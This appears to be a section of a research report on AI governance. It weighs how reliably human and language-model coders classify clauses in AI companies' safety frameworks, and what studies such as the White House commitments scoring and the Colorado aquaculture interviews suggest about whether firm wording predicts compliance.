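Coding a framework clause by clause is worthwhile only if two careful people would get roughly the same result. Even then, the result describes only the text, and a company may keep a loosely worded promise or break a firm one. Coders agree well on some parts of the grammar and poorly on others. There is much less evidence on whether the wording of a promise predicts what the company does.

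### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two coders label the same way. It can flatter them, because two people who use one label nearly all the time will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

For two coders and simple labels, *D*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which they disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would disagree if the same labels were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

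Suppose two coders label 20 clauses as duties or permissions and disagree on two of them. Their raw agreement is 90%, but alpha depends on the mix of duties and permissions.

| | Mixed text | Text with almost only duties |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "duty" | 9 | 18 |
| Both chose "permission" | 9 | 0 |
| They disagreed | 2 | 2 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.51 | 0.10 |
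| Alpha | 0.81 | −0.03 |

In the second text, 38 of the 40 labels are "duty", so labels assigned at random would disagree about as rarely as the coders did. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for such chance agreement, and its usual minimum is 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The two coders never agreed on a permission, and there is no evidence that they can recognise one. This is a problem for coding frameworks, because a single override or sanction can matter more than dozens of ordinary clauses.

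### Which parts of a clause cause trouble

In *Comparing Formal and Informal Institutions with the Institutional Grammar Tool*, an early test of the grammar, Siddiki, Basurto and Weible (2010) split four Colorado legal documents on aquaculture into 346 statements. One researcher coded every statement, and a second coded 35 from a single document.

| Part | Agreement | Statements agreed, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
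| Or else | 100% | 35 |
| Deontic | 97% | 34 |
| Aim | 94% | 33 |
| Attribute | 86% | 30 |
| Object | 86% | 30 |
| Condition | 80% | 28 |

These are raw percentages. The perfect score for the "or else" means little, because very few statements in the four documents had one and the coders mostly had to agree that it was absent.

Agreement also looks higher when measured for each part of a statement than it would for whole statements. The coders disagreed 20 times across 35 statements. If each disagreement fell in a different statement, they coded only 15 statements (43%) identically. If the disagreements overlapped as much as possible, they coded 28 (80%) identically. A verdict on enforceability depends on every part being coded correctly, so it is less reliable than the coding of any single part. Conditions were the hardest part to code, and they include the triggers on which most of the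 strongest AI promises depend.

Coders can also disagree about whether there is a statement to code. When Watkins and Westphal extracted statements from interviews about ecological restoration, they agreed 80% of the time. The other 20% were statements that only one of them had found. After discussion, each accepted the other's finds, so a coder working alone would have missed some statements.

Zhu has the most detailed reliability figures for AI frameworks, though nearly all of them are based on coding by language models. One model first coded the 710 commitments under Zhu's direction. The same model then repeated the work three times without access to the earlier codes, and two other models coded a sample of 50. The table gives alpha for each question.

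| Question | The three repeat runs, compared with each other | The two other models, compared with Zhu's final codes |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change material? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Did the company keep, weaken, strengthen or remove the commitment? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Did the company announce the change, partially announce it or stay silent? | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

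The last two figures are below Krippendorff's minimum. Nearly all the disagreement was about partial announcements. The two models matched Zhu's codes 94% of the time on the simpler question of whether the company's account pointed to the change at all. The lenient rate of silent revision is therefore the more reliable of Zhu's two headline figures.

One of Zhu's checks shows the same problem as the second column of the worked example. Fresh copies of the model recoded 249 disputed rows and matched Zhu on materiality 93% of the time, but alpha was only 0.43 because almost every row was material.

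Zhu was the only human coder, so these checks depend on models. The models all belong to Anthropic's Claude family and all followed Zhu's codebook, so they could share a misreading and still agree with one another. Their agreement shows that the codebook is clear enough to follow consistently, but other people need to check whether the codes are right, and Zhu has published the materials for doing so. The codings original to this report have had no second coder, so the close calls among them, such as treating "commit not to" as "must not", deserve the most doubt.

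### Software and language models as coders

With Frantz's IG Parser, the coder decides how to classify each part of a sentence and marks it by hand. The program checks the notation and turns it into a table or a diagram. Frantz built it partly because researchers had encoded statements in such different ways that their studies were hard to compare. Pieper, reviewing 48 empirical articles published between 2010 and 2021, describes the grammar as flexible and adaptable. That flexibility is useful within a single study but makes it harder to compare studies.

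Other systems try to do the coding itself. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract duties from the EU's AI Act, the GDPR (its data protection law) and its Digital Services Act. Legal experts checked 30 sentences from each law. The model correctly classified 84% of them by type, such as duty, definition or permission. It identified who owed the duty in 90% of cases, but the conditions that triggered it in only 70%, and in only 45% for the GDPR. Like the human coders in Colorado, the model was much better at identifying actors and actions than conditions.

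That system would need changes before it could be used on a safety framework. It first keeps only sentences with words such as "shall", "must" or "should". "Will" is not on the list, so most of AI companies' promises would never reach the model.

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) shows that an automated coding system can become much less accurate when rules are worded differently. Its system classified the rules of one Asian university with 86.9% accuracy, but on lease contracts its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels) fell from 0.81 to 0.37. It missed nearly all the permissions because leases grant them with the words "shall be entitled to", and the system had learned to treat "shall" as marking a duty. An AI safety framework that expresses a ban as "the model is not deployed" could cause similar errors.

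In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) converted four policy documents into rules that software can check. Their system found between 55% and 76% of the passages that human coders had marked as containing rules, and did worst on the AI Act. They report that it sometimes fails to distinguish "may", "should" and "shall" and has difficulty with exceptions inside exceptions. Agreement among the human coders, corrected for chance, was also imperfect, at 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.63 on whom the rule applied to.

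Datla and colleagues also used a model to classify whether each rule could be tested with a clear pass or fail. It classified 75% of the rules in Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI as testable, compared with 33% in the part of the AI Act they used. Regulators can impose fines for breaching the Act but not the Microsoft standard, so a high share of testable rules is a poor guide to whether anyone can enforce them.

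Some of these error rates are probably out of date, because Dal Pont's team used Llama 3.3 and Datla's used GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the models that disagreed with Zhu about partial announcements were recent, and better models will not settle a question if the codebook allows two answers. For now, it is sensible to have a model find and split the clauses, and two people code the triggers, exceptions and overrides.

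### Why a total score misleads

The percentage of a framework's clauses that are binding depends partly on how coders split its sentences. If a framework has ten duties and ten permissions, half of its clauses are binding. Suppose one of the duties reads, "We will design, run, review and publish tests of every frontier model." A coder who splits it into four, as the codebook for the grammar recommends for separate actions, now has 13 duties among 23 clauses, or 57%, even though the company hasn't promised anything more.

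Zhu's figures also depend on how changes are counted. When each commitment is counted separately, 64% of material changes lacked a full announcement. Grouping the 392 changes by section of the framework produces 170 units and lowers the share to 49%, or to 58% under a different rule for sections with mixed results. All three figures are correct, so a company could honestly quote whichever it preferred.

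An override distorts a total even more. Suppose the imaginary company adds one sentence to its original 20 clauses: "The chief executive may waive any requirement in this policy." The share of duties falls only from 50% to 48%, but the chief executive can now cancel all ten. OpenAI's clause letting its leadership decide without the advisory group is a narrower example from a real framework. A coder can record overrides by listing, next to each duty, every other clause that can cancel it. This list is longer than a percentage and harder to put in a headline, but it shows the override, which is the most important sentence in the policy.

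### What a rubric sees that a parse does not

Stelling and colleagues instead began with a rubric of 65 criteria for a good framework and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. The table shows the rubric's four equally weighted dimensions. "Best available" is the score of an imaginary company that copied the strongest existing practice on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median company | Best available |
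|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap in governance is the most telling. Companies can't blame immature science for it, because rivals have already written the missing provisions.

The main advantage of a rubric is that it shows what a framework leaves out. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A coder who parses sentences can assess only what a company has written, and so could rate a short, firmly worded framework highly even if it ignored half the dangers.

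The rubric penalises both loose wording and missing practices, so a low score could come from either. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a patient reader can separate the two. Clause coding separates them from the start, and it also shows how clauses interact, for example when a definition in one section narrows a duty in another.

Neither method measures whether a threshold is well set. A company that sets one so high that a dangerous model would not reach it gets the same credit as a company that sets it well.

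The rubric's reliability is also hard to judge. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything for consistency. This doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree, though it is a sensible way to settle on a score. The authors did the work at SaferAI, and they disclose that it also contributed to the framework of G42, the company they ranked third.

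### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The best study of conduct so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, then looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

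The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while the others had more than fifteen.

Two members of the research team scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) before the whole team settled the rest. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, since each question has only two possible answers and points were awarded about half the time. If the two scorers gave points about as often as the final scores do, alpha is roughly 0.51 (an estimate made for this report), which is below Krippendorff's minimum. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. With agreement this low, small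 differences between companies mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to be explained by scoring disagreements.

The study can't show whether firm wording makes companies more likely to comply, because all 16 signed essentially the same text, but it does allow a rough comparison between commitments. The middle column of the next table is this report's own coding.

| What the companies promised | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
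|---|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | Definite | 16 |
| Set up a programme to detect insider threats | Definite | 1 or 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Open-ended | 12 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | Open-ended | 0 |

The definite promises have both the highest score and nearly the lowest, so something other than wording must account for most of the variation. Companies like to advertise what their models can do, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they watch their own staff. ("1 or 2" reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which gives Palantir no credit for protecting model weights in the text and full credit in its detailed results. The average score for weight security is 17% or 23% accordingly.)

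A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could score zero despite having an excellent insider-threat programme that it never mentions. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Points can also mislead. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either. In the grammar, the duty of those eight companies was never triggered, which is different from being fulfilled. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

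The scores also lack a baseline. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly if it had never gone to the White House.

Eight companies appear in both this study and the rubric of Stelling and colleagues, which allows a crude test of whether companies with stronger frameworks also do better on their White House promises.

| Company | Safety framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
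| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (calculated for this report), where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. This result is easy to overinterpret because both studies scored public documents, so a company with a large policy team that writes a lot would do well in both. The studies also scored different promises, and most of the frameworks scored in the first column were newer than the evidence behind the second. The correlation shows that companies that write more about safety in one place tend to do so in another.

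Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, but the watchdog AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of safety practices beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Fish farmers and their regulators

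After coding the Colorado rules, Siddiki and colleagues interviewed seven people who lived under them, including farm owners, officials and the state's fish pathologist. Five of them also sorted cards, each describing an action from the regulations, by whether in practice they must, must not, may or may not do it. One of the five held two posts and sorted a set for each.

The answers matched the written rules between 27.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the role. They tended to match best for "must" statements, and the researchers suggest this is because people know their duties better than their options. This result is the closest the literature comes to directly linking a coded deontic to what people do, and it modestly favours firm wording. But the exercise measured what people believed they had to do, and someone can know a duty and still neglect it.

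The interviews explain some of the mismatch. An administrator who applied the rules said he feared the disapproval of farmers he respected, so he read "must" leniently when a lapse did no harm. Fines mattered least to him. Two others put guilt or shame first. When the researchers asked why so few of the rules had penalties attached, three people blamed a lack of enforcement capacity, and two enforcers said they preferred to deal with each case separately.

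Informal pressure made some people more careful to obey, but it also made an enforcer more reluctant to insist. An AI safety officer who has to tell respected colleagues that their model can't ship may feel much the same reluctance, whatever the framework requires.

The published article, *Using the institutional grammar tool to understand regulatory compliance* (2012), reports that compliance also depended on whether people thought a rule was appropriate and whether they had helped to design it. *Rules and decision making* reports that fish farmers in Florida were more likely to comply if they thought the enforcers were knowledgeable, if they cared about their reputation among their peers, or if they felt strong guilt about breaking the rules.

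This evidence suggests that AI companies should be unusually good at following their frameworks because they wrote the rules themselves, which is a point in favour of letting them do so. But the comparison is limited because AI developers may gain far more by breaking their rules. A farmer who skips a fish-health test saves a little money and trouble, while a developer that skips a safety test might beat a rival to market with a product worth billions.

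### Rules on paper and rules in use

*Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Cole, 2017) describes three ways the rules on paper can relate to the rules in use.

Written rules and conduct are sometimes practically the same. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, and nobody seriously tries to get round it. Sometimes a social norm modifies the written rule. American drivers commonly go about five miles an hour over the speed limit and expect the police to let them. Sometimes the written rule has no effect. Shasta County in California had detailed law on whether ranchers must fence their cattle in or neighbours must fence them out, but the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that hardly anyone there knew it, including the local lawyers. Neighbours shared the cost of fences because they thought decent neighbours should.

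A coder working from the text can't tell which of these describes a given clause. "We will test every model before release" could be as firm in practice as the age limit. Staff might instead test every model except minor updates, or the engineers might never have read the commitment.

A written rule can still matter when people routinely stretch it. A driver ticketed for going three miles an hour over the speed limit would lose in court, however unfair that felt, because the court would apply the posted limit. Cole argues that the formal rule prevails if it conflicts with the working rule, the one people follow in practice. A purely voluntary framework has no court to enforce the formal rule, so after enough exceptions the working rule may be the only one left.

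Cole also warns against assuming that the working rule is better than the formal one. Some social norms are inefficient or abhorrent, as when southern US states continued to oppress Black citizens for decades despite their constitutional rights. An AI company's staff might ignore a clumsy safety rule for good reasons, or just to meet a launch deadline.

### What a real test would need

No published study appears to link the coded strength of clauses to compliance across frontier developers. Such a study would be hard to do because outsiders can detect some breaches more easily than others.

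Counting known breaches can make firm promises look less reliable than vague ones, because breaches of firm promises are easier to detect. Suppose companies make 100 firm promises and break 10, and make 100 vague ones and break 30. If outsiders detect 80% of the firm breaches but only 10% of the vague ones, they will count eight broken firm promises and three broken vague ones, even though companies broke three times as many vague ones. The known cases have this pattern. xAI's lapse on dishonesty came to light because its limit was a number, while OpenAI's critics and defenders still read the GPT-5.3-Codex clause differently.

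Even with perfect information, selection would make it hard to tell whether firm wording affects conduct. Companies probably write most firmly about things they already do or can easily manage. If they kept those promises, a researcher would find that strong clauses correlate with good conduct, even though strengthening a weak clause might change nothing.

Researchers could reduce both problems by following one company over time. Zhu's collection of dated versions shows when each promise became stronger or weaker, and someone with access to internal records could compare the company's conduct before and after each change. For instance, records of Google DeepMind's yearly reviews would show whether it did less work on its framework after it stopped promising yearly updates. The researcher would also have to check whether the conduct changed before the wording did, since a company may loosen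 a promise because it has already stopped keeping it.
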